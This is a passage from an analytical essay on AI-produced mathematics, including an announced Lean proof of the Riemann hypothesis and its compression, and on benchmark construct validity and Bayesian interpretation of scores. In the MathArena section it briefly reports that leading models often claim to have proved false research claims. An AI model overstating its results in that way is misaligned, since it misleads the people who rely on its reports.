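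If this account is accurate, Claude supplied reformulations as well as calculations. A proposal that astonishes an expert and then seems inevitable also resembles the sign Gowers was waiting for. However, the account is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. He also chose the setting in which the decisive step made sense, so the letter does not show that Claude could have found the proof without him.

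*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it:

1. **The estimate.** Certain combinations of prime sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for Y as large as one likes and every small ε. This step uses the chains of theta lifts.
2. **The analysis.** A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would break that ceiling. With ε = 0.01, the ceiling at x = 10²⁰ is about 10^11.8, while a zero with real part 0.7 would cause waves of about 10¹⁴, ignoring constants.
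3. **The reflection.** Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2. With none to the right, there are none to the left.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Number theorists could have written the other two steps long ago if they had known the estimate.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. The code contains 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). That is probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge himself has not mastered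 large parts of the argument.

None of this casts doubt on the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

The length is a poor guide to how many ideas the proof contains. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried to shrink the archive by deleting code that the main theorems never use, but this could remove at most about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled.

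Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, then rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude in a few days. The compact version, published as *grh-lean*, has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. It compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. A longer edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations for human readers.

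If the 6.6% refers to lines, the final argument alone had about 1.15 million of them, fifteen times as many as the whole compact proof, so leaving out unneeded tools can't account for the difference. Sernau unrolled definitions, replacing names with what they stand for, and then rolled them up again into new ones. For example, one file might define a "frame" as a four-sided figure with four right angles, and a "tile" as a frame with equal sides. Another might define a "diamond" as a four-sided figure with equal sides, and a "block" as a diamond with four right angles. Unrolling these definitions shows that "tile" and "block" mean the same thing. One new definition, "square", can replace both, and every lemma that the files had proved twice needs only one proof.

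Unrolling makes the text longer at first, much as cut elimination does, and choosing better abstractions afterwards shortens it. The original proof was therefore long partly because its definitions were badly chosen. This agrees with Axiom's remark about its Putnam proofs that AI did not yet choose the abstraction that makes a problem easy. But Claude also took part in this rewriting.

A proof's length doesn't measure how many ideas it contains, since the rewrite was more than 99% shorter and proved the same theorem. Length doesn't measure effort either, because the short version took extra work and finished proofs omit failed attempts. The 650 unsuccessful ideas from Claude's earlier run would not have made the proof longer. Paolo Ruffini's 1799 argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five took 500 pages, while Niels Henrik Abel's 1824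 proof took six.

A proof's length still sets an upper limit on the size of its new ideas. The proof has to include every idea it uses that is not already in the library, so a solver who starts with the same library needs at most 76,000 lines of new ideas. The length doesn't set a minimum, because someone may later shorten the proof.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page solution of the invariant subspace problem that names Claude as its author. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, and computer checkers accepted a formal version of it.

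The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace. A bounded linear operator maps vectors to vectors and stretches them by at most a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator keeps every vector of the subspace inside it. In n-dimensional complex space, with n at least 2, every operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, because it has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number. In infinite dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvectors. The shift, which turns (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) into (0, a₁, a₂, …), has none, but it still has invariant subspaces, such as the sequences that begin with 0.

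This is another counterexample, but checking it takes more than a calculation. The proof has to show that, for every nonzero vector v, linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space, so the result is partly a general theorem about one operator, T.

Five pages of prose can't be compared directly with 76,000 lines of Lean, because a paper can cite known theorems and leave routine steps to the reader. It is more useful to compare the proof with Per Enflo's paper of about 100 pages, published in 1987, which constructed an operator of this kind on a different sort of space. Claude's proof may be short because it contains a better idea, or because decades of research after Enflo made a short proof possible. Experts will have to compare the constructions to find out.

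### Search and recombination, or new ideas

The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. A proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and a system that has read the literature of every field can search across all of them. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields to test whether AI proofs range more widely across fields than human proofs do. The Riemann proof spread over 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and for three theorems that people had proved.

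Zador mostly acknowledges the map's limits. He is not a mathematician, and a program assigned each file to a field based on the names in it. The original Riemann archive also contains many of its own tools, whereas a proof that imports them from Lean's library may seem to use fewer fields than it does. Repeating the analysis on Sernau's compact version would help show how much this matters.

The scale of some projects fits well with the interpretation that AI solves these problems by search. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes and had a proposed solution after 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent. The search was guided, though. Groups of agents explored different versions of the problem, and OpenAI fed an intermediate result about the simpler Euler equations back into the search.

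Claude's 650 failed ideas are very few compared with the millions of positions Deep Blue examined every second. Most possible arguments are nonsense, so a solver that needs only hundreds of attempts must reject nearly all of them without trying them. Gowers's "nose" may therefore be a matter of degree, and these systems had at least some of it.

One interpretation is recombination, meaning that models mainly apply known techniques where nobody had thought to use them. Schneier on Security puts every AI result that isn't a counterexample in this category. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is consistent with this interpretation, since it uses Stepanov's method and theta lifts, which are both decades old. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of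 the last 50 years.

Others see a larger change. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. He bases this more on the importance of the theorem than on the content of the proof. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a better argument that the result was not a product of selection. He argues that AI may have solved earlier famous problems because they happened to suit it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance.

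The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea. Chaining about √X theta lifts to imitate multiplicity uses only known objects, but no number theorist had found this reformulation, and that is enough to make a problem conceptually difficult. Cook's short proof of the pigeonhole principle likewise adds only new names for combinations of old variables. The facts so far rule out blind search and recall of a finished proof as the source of the Riemann proof, but they do not yet show whether it contains a method that people will want to use elsewhere.

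Only people who understand the proof can settle that, and in late November Kevin Buzzard, a leader in formalising mathematics, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him alongside Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for a first proof and more for finding the right one. The work has begun, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on December 1 hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof.

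### AI and human accounts of the same problems

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by recording which earlier results each proof cites. The citations in two AI proofs were nearly twice as similar as those in an AI proof and a human one, which suggests that models share a style, at least in elementary geometry. AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs.

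Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compares public accounts of AI results on 11 research problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The problems include Navier–Stokes and the unit-distance conjecture. Text classifiers scored every document on six features. The table gives the AI average minus the human average, in standard deviations of the human papers:

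| Feature | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connects different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| States assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raises further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explains its method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

Leaving out any one problem did not change the direction of any difference. The second row is consistent with Zador's map and with the recombination reading. But Ding stresses that the scores describe how texts present research, not how anyone thought. The comparison is also uneven because the human papers dealt with problems that were still open, so their authors naturally claimed less and asked more questions than a company announcing a solution. This is a weaker excuse for the missing explanations of method, since a paper that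 solves a problem has even more reason to explain how.

### Judging in advance whether a problem needs a new idea

Experts had thought of the Riemann hypothesis as a conceptual problem, and most expected it to remain open for a long time:

| Date | Source | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Quanta Magazine | Mathematicians have no idea how to prove it |
| March 2026 | Terence Tao | It probably needs a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas |
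| July 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | A proof in the 2040s |
| August 2026 | James Maynard, number theorist | No pathway from the approaches in Claude's earlier work |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | It needs something beyond current AI; people and AI may make further progress around 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | A proof in 2035 |

The 2024 entry comes from Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers*, and Zador reports both of Tao's remarks. In May 2026, Scientific American still titled an article *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Mowshowitz notes that many people on Metaculus rarely update their forecasts, so the site's dates were probably somewhat later than its users actually expected.

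The predicted dates were badly wrong, but the mathematical judgements hold up better. Maynard spoke only about the approaches behind the August result, and the eventual proof developed from a different method. In March, Tao allowed for a new connection between areas, and the link between Stepanov's multiplicity and chains of theta lifts may be one. He may have correctly identified what the problem needed but misjudged how soon an AI system could help supply it.

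According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. If that is correct, the more pessimistic experts made an understandable mistake. When experts say that known methods don't work, they can only mean that the combinations people have tried don't work. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five tools from a thousand, and a field with few people working on its hardest problem will have tried almost none of them. To those people, lacking the right combination of known tools feels the same as lacking a new concept.

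The Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields is an earlier example. André Weil first proved it in the 1940s using deep algebraic geometry, but almost thirty years later Stepanov found an elementary argument for an important class of these curves. A proof shows that its ideas are enough to solve a problem, but rarely that they are necessary, so even a solved problem can turn out to be conceptually easier than it looked.

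## What a benchmark score supports

A benchmark score, like a solved problem, does not by itself show what ability produced it. Psychologists have worked on this issue for decades, because they also use test answers to infer abilities that nobody can observe directly.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. For example, the same AIME score might be good evidence that a model can answer hard school problems but poor evidence that it can find new ideas.

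Messick describes two ways that interpreting a test score can go wrong. The test may leave out part of the construct, which he calls underrepresentation, or scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Such reasons can make a test too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. In a benchmark for conceptual ability, a page of error-prone algebra makes a problem too hard, and an answer that a model can guess from small cases or find in an old preprint makes it too easy. These errors shift the score in opposite directions, so a plausible total can contain a lot of both.

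Whether a skill is relevant to a benchmark depends on the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Arithmetic errors distort the results of a test of conceptual ability, but they are part of what a test of engineering calculations should measure. Benchmark designers therefore have to say which ability they intend to measure.

Many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles presenting these benchmarks, 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52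 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues also note that AIME contestants have no calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score does not predict accuracy on larger numbers. They add that in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, arithmetic slips can hide good reasoning. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator for this reason, but other testers may not. Bean and colleagues would prefer the model to answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, much as Cheng and colleagues scored formulas separately from arithmetic.

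### Three models with the same total

Suppose a benchmark has 80 computational problems and 20 conceptual ones, and three models each score 80. The last column gives the score each model would get on a benchmark with 20 computational and 80 conceptual problems if its success rate on each type stayed the same.

| Model | Computational (of 80) | Conceptual (of 20) | Total | Total with the mix reversed |
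|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80 | 95 |

Model A calculates perfectly and never finds an idea, while C finds every idea but fails a quarter of the calculations. The total can't distinguish them because it gives one equation with two unknowns. If a model solves a share a of the computational problems and a share b of the conceptual ones, then

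80a + 20b = 80

This puts a between 75% and 100% but allows b to be anything from 0% to 100%.

A different mix can also reverse a ranking. A model that solves every computational problem and 10% of the conceptual ones scores 82 on the first benchmark, two points above B, but 28 on the second, 52 points below B. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general analysis, which treats a score as an average over a benchmark's particular mix of easy and hard problems. Of the 25 benchmarks examined, 10 were far from an even spread, meaning that their problems would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full range of difficulty to be spread evenly. But this analysis puts all problems on a single difficulty scale, so a benchmark with an even spread could still contain no conceptual problems.

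Very high totals are more informative. A model that scores 98 on the first benchmark must have solved at least 18 of the 20 conceptual problems, even if it solved all the others. GPT-6 Astra scored 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath's top tier, so it missed at most one of the problems there that needed an idea. It remains uncertain whether Astra used those ideas or solved the problems without them.

If the two abilities are distinct, benchmarks that test one should rank models differently from benchmarks that test the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for other abilities, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as closely as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. The study also predicted individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, using either one ability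 per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding the second ability improved the predictions by 0.011 for pairs of a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The method of marking also affected the rankings. In one analysis, a shared format was about twice as strong a predictor of similar rankings as a shared concept.

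None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Model size can have the same effect on the abilities of language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark results with standard factor analysis often just stand in for model size. Larger models are probably better at both calculating and finding ideas, so the two abilities could look inseparable across models even if they are quite different. Experiments that give the same model a calculator or a hint avoid this problem because the model's size stays the same.

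### What one solved problem adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a success should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can form new abstractions, and the model then solves a problem that was written to need one. Models with this ability would solve it 50% of the time. Models without it would still solve it 40% of the time, by calculation, recall or guessing. The reader's new belief should be

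(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.10 / 0.42 ≈ 24%

The success adds only four percentage points because it was almost as likely without the ability. Now suppose that an expert also reads the solution and rules out the known shortcuts. If a model without the ability would produce such a solution only 5% of the time, the belief becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

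All these figures are invented. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two success rates, which is 1.25 before the inspection and 10 after it. Readers who start from different beliefs will still disagree afterwards:

| Starting belief | After a correct answer | After an inspected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 34% |
| 20% | 24% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% | 91% |

Keeping the 50% figure after the inspection assumes that a model with the ability never takes a shortcut. If half of its successes use shortcuts, the rates are 25% and 5%, and the belief that the model has the ability rises from 20% to only 56%.

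A failure is also weak evidence. It would lower the belief from 20% to 17%, since models with the ability fail half the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests in general, that a single success or failure does not prove whether a model has a capacity. The required answer format or the length of the prompt may have caused the failure.

Ten correct answers in ten attempts, with nobody reading the solutions, would raise the belief to 70%, about as much as one inspected solution would. This assumes that the ten successes are independent and that nobody left out any failures. If one remembered technique solves all ten problems, they count for little more than a single success. If a company tries twenty problems and announces one success, the belief should stay at about 20%, because a model without the ability would almost certainly have solved at least one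 of them.

The hardest figure to estimate is the success rate of a solver without the ability. One way to estimate it is to give similar problems to a solver that certainly lacks the ability, such as a program that computes small cases and extrapolates. If the program gets 8 of 20 answers right, 40% is a sensible first estimate, although a language model may use other shortcuts.

### What to report

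A reader can make these inferences only if the evaluators publish more than a total. A useful report would include:

- scores by source of difficulty, with margins of error, using labels that people assigned before any model attempted the problems
- scores with and without a calculator, with and without the key idea, and with both kinds of help together
- scores on perturbed problems, including some where the old method works and some where it fails
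- the results of reading a random sample of the correct solutions, including how many used a shortcut
- the computation used, including the number of attempts, the tokens written and the way the system chose its final answer.

With these additions, models A and B no longer look alike. All the figures below are invented, and the totals and subtotals come from the earlier example.

| | Model A | Model B |
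|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Computational problems | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Computational problems with a calculator | 80 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Computational problems altered so that the usual method fails | 4 of 80 | 55 of 80 |
| Conceptual problems | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Conceptual problems with the key idea stated | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct conceptual solutions that used a shortcut | none to inspect | 3 of 16 |
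| Tokens per problem | 20,000 | 400,000 |

Nearly all the points Model B lost on the computational problems came from slips, since a calculator recovers 15 of the 16. Model A can use most ideas it is given but does not find them itself, and it depends on familiar methods. Without the shortcuts, B still has 13 conceptual solutions. However, B wrote 20 times as much text as A, and A might find some of the ideas with the same allowance. Running A again with 400,000 tokens would test this.

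The separate scores are less precise when each group of problems is small. For a model that solves 16 of 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%, compared with 70% to 87% for one that solves 64 of 80. Twenty conceptual problems are enough to distinguish model A from model B, but not to rank two similar models.

The labels and the inspection both depend on judgement. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of the finished proof. He added that this is dangerous when evaluating a model, because critics can keep changing their criteria. Evaluators can reduce the risk by writing down in advance what they would count as the intended idea and what they would count as a shortcut. They should also include a third category for good ideas that nobody expected.

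MathArena already does part of this. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that the platform reports final-answer contests, proof contests and research problems separately, and publishes costs and nearly all model outputs, so outsiders can inspect the solutions. Its BrokenArXiv benchmark tests whether models reject false research claims, which even leading models often say they have proved. But these categories describe the task and how it is marked, not why the problems are difficult. MathArena also runs its research problems without tools, because they come from public papers that a web search could find. A calculator without internet access would avoid that problem and allow the comparison.

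The full procedure takes six runs per problem, one for each of four combinations of help and one for each of two altered versions. For 100 problems, that is 600 runs per model before any repeats. Evaluators who can't do that many could start by reading solutions, since one inspected solution in the Bayesian example gave about as much evidence as ten correct answers.

### The objection that only results matter

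Someone who needs a theorem proved may reasonably object that none of this matters, and that calling a long calculation a shortcut seems to assume that the human route is the proper one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls this mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which means deciding that a model lacks real competence because it reaches human-level results by a different strategy. The paper gives addition as an example. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, but one that has learned a general algorithm can, even if no person adds that way.

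Chess is the classic case of calculation beating human insight. McCarthy (1989) noted in a draft paper that the machine Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as its opponent. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written after Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov, McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told his AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He also observed that many people were rushing to explain that Deep Blue wasn't actually intelligent. Experiments had found that chess programs played better on faster computers, contrary to what many people had argued, and computer scientist Hans Berliner told Science News (1997) that "Brute force is a practical way of doing things." Experts likewise expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved for decades, until Alpöge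 and Claude proved it in November 2026.

The objection is correct for finished work and for new tasks that closely resemble the old ones. A user who only needs the answer has no reason to prefer an elegant argument to a complete case analysis, and a model that solves this year's AIME geometry problems with coordinates will probably solve next year's the same way.

But people also use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on quite different tasks, and for that purpose the model's method matters. We can judge the method without using a human standard, because any solver can lack a suitable method, and a model can find one through an abstraction that no person would choose. Millière and Rathkopf themselves judge competence by how general and flexible a strategy is, and the strategies that computational and conceptual difficulty call for may differ in generality and flexibility.

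Calculation carries over to tasks where the method is known, the number of steps is manageable and results can be checked quickly. Suppose a search has to go through a million candidates. If a program can check each one in a thousandth of a second, the search takes 17 minutes. If an expert has to study each one for an hour, it takes 114 years of nonstop work. Chess is ideal for calculation because the rules determine every legal move and who has won. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov suggested that the approach of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, might extend to any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". Lean can also check proofs quickly, so calculation can achieve a lot in mathematics. But Lean can't check whether a definition will be useful or whether a conjecture is worth proving.

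A good concept may help solve problems it wasn't invented for. The mathematician David Bessis describes a case from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). One of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and building a framework for it. One of the definitions then became what he calls a magic ingredient in his solution of a different problem, a classical conjecture about complex reflection groups. This is one person's account of a successful definition, and mathematicians have less reason to write about unsuccessful ones.

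### Evidence for wider transfer

It is much less certain whether models benefit from concepts in this way. The most direct evidence is about known methods. For its main experiment, *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to generate 2,000 problems in four groups, one for each pairing of a topic (probability or combinatorics) with a method (finding an invariant or double counting). An invariant is a quantity that stays the same while other things change. Double counting means counting the same collection in two ways and comparing the results.

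The researchers trained five small models on one group at a time, then tested each model on a group that shared only the method or only the topic with its training problems. Accuracy averaged 10.8 percentage points higher after training on the same method than after training on the same topic. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Same-method training did better in all 40 comparisons.

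One model, Qwen3-4B, originally solved 28.8% of the combinatorics problems based on invariants. Training on probability problems with invariants raised this to 50.8%, whereas training on combinatorics problems with double counting lowered it to 22.9%. Similar wording can't explain the advantage, because problems that shared a topic were worded more alike than problems that shared a method. Goudarzi and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a method can transfer from one topic to another. But the methods were standard and the training solutions spelled them out, so a model that invents a method might still not recognise other uses for it.

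Models with nearly equal mathematics scores can also differ greatly on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
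|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Average of four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Judging by the AIME results alone, the two copies should have been about equally useful, but they were not. This counts against the view that only the score matters, but it doesn't show that concepts made the difference. The researchers compared training methods, not ways of solving problems, and imitation may have made the first copy forget other skills.

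Evidence from inside a model is more specific but covers a narrower kind of transfer. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used Blocks World puzzles with disguised action names. As the model reasoned, it adapted its internal representations to the structure of the puzzle. It could still work effectively after the researchers replaced its representations for one set of names with an average over several sets. The model had apparently formed an abstraction that did not depend on the names, though the underlying puzzle was always the same.

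Researchers can also train a model to propose abstractions. In *RLAD* (2025), one model writes a short note for a problem, and its reward is the success rate of a second model that tries to solve the problem using the note. Even before this training, notes that summarised earlier solution attempts improved performance on mathematics by 30%. These notes contain useful procedures and facts, so they are closer to hints than to new concepts. The reward also depends only on the problem at hand, so a note that would help with many other problems gets no extra reward.

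Other findings suggest that success on a benchmark often doesn't carry over to other tasks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested abstraction with tasks in invented languages. The tasks were difficult for models that had done well on established benchmarks, including a model that had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that some of those benchmarks have poor construct validity.

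Litt had a similar impression of AI models in mathematics in early 2026. He told Epoch AI that models made real attempts at combinatorics questions, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a nearby result in the literature and added one or two steps. Later systems have solved far harder problems, so this may no longer be true. Litt also doubted that there is a sharp line between applying known techniques and inventing a new one, since a new technique may consist of a hundred old things put together. If he is right, the ability to form concepts and any advantage in transfer are both matters of degree.

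Nobody appears to have tested the transfer claim directly. A test would need pairs of models like A and B, with the same total but different scores on conceptual problems. Researchers would compare them in a field that neither had trained on heavily, where the standard methods fail and checking answers takes a lot of work. If the conceptual scores predicted the results no better than the totals did, the objection would be right for most practical purposes.
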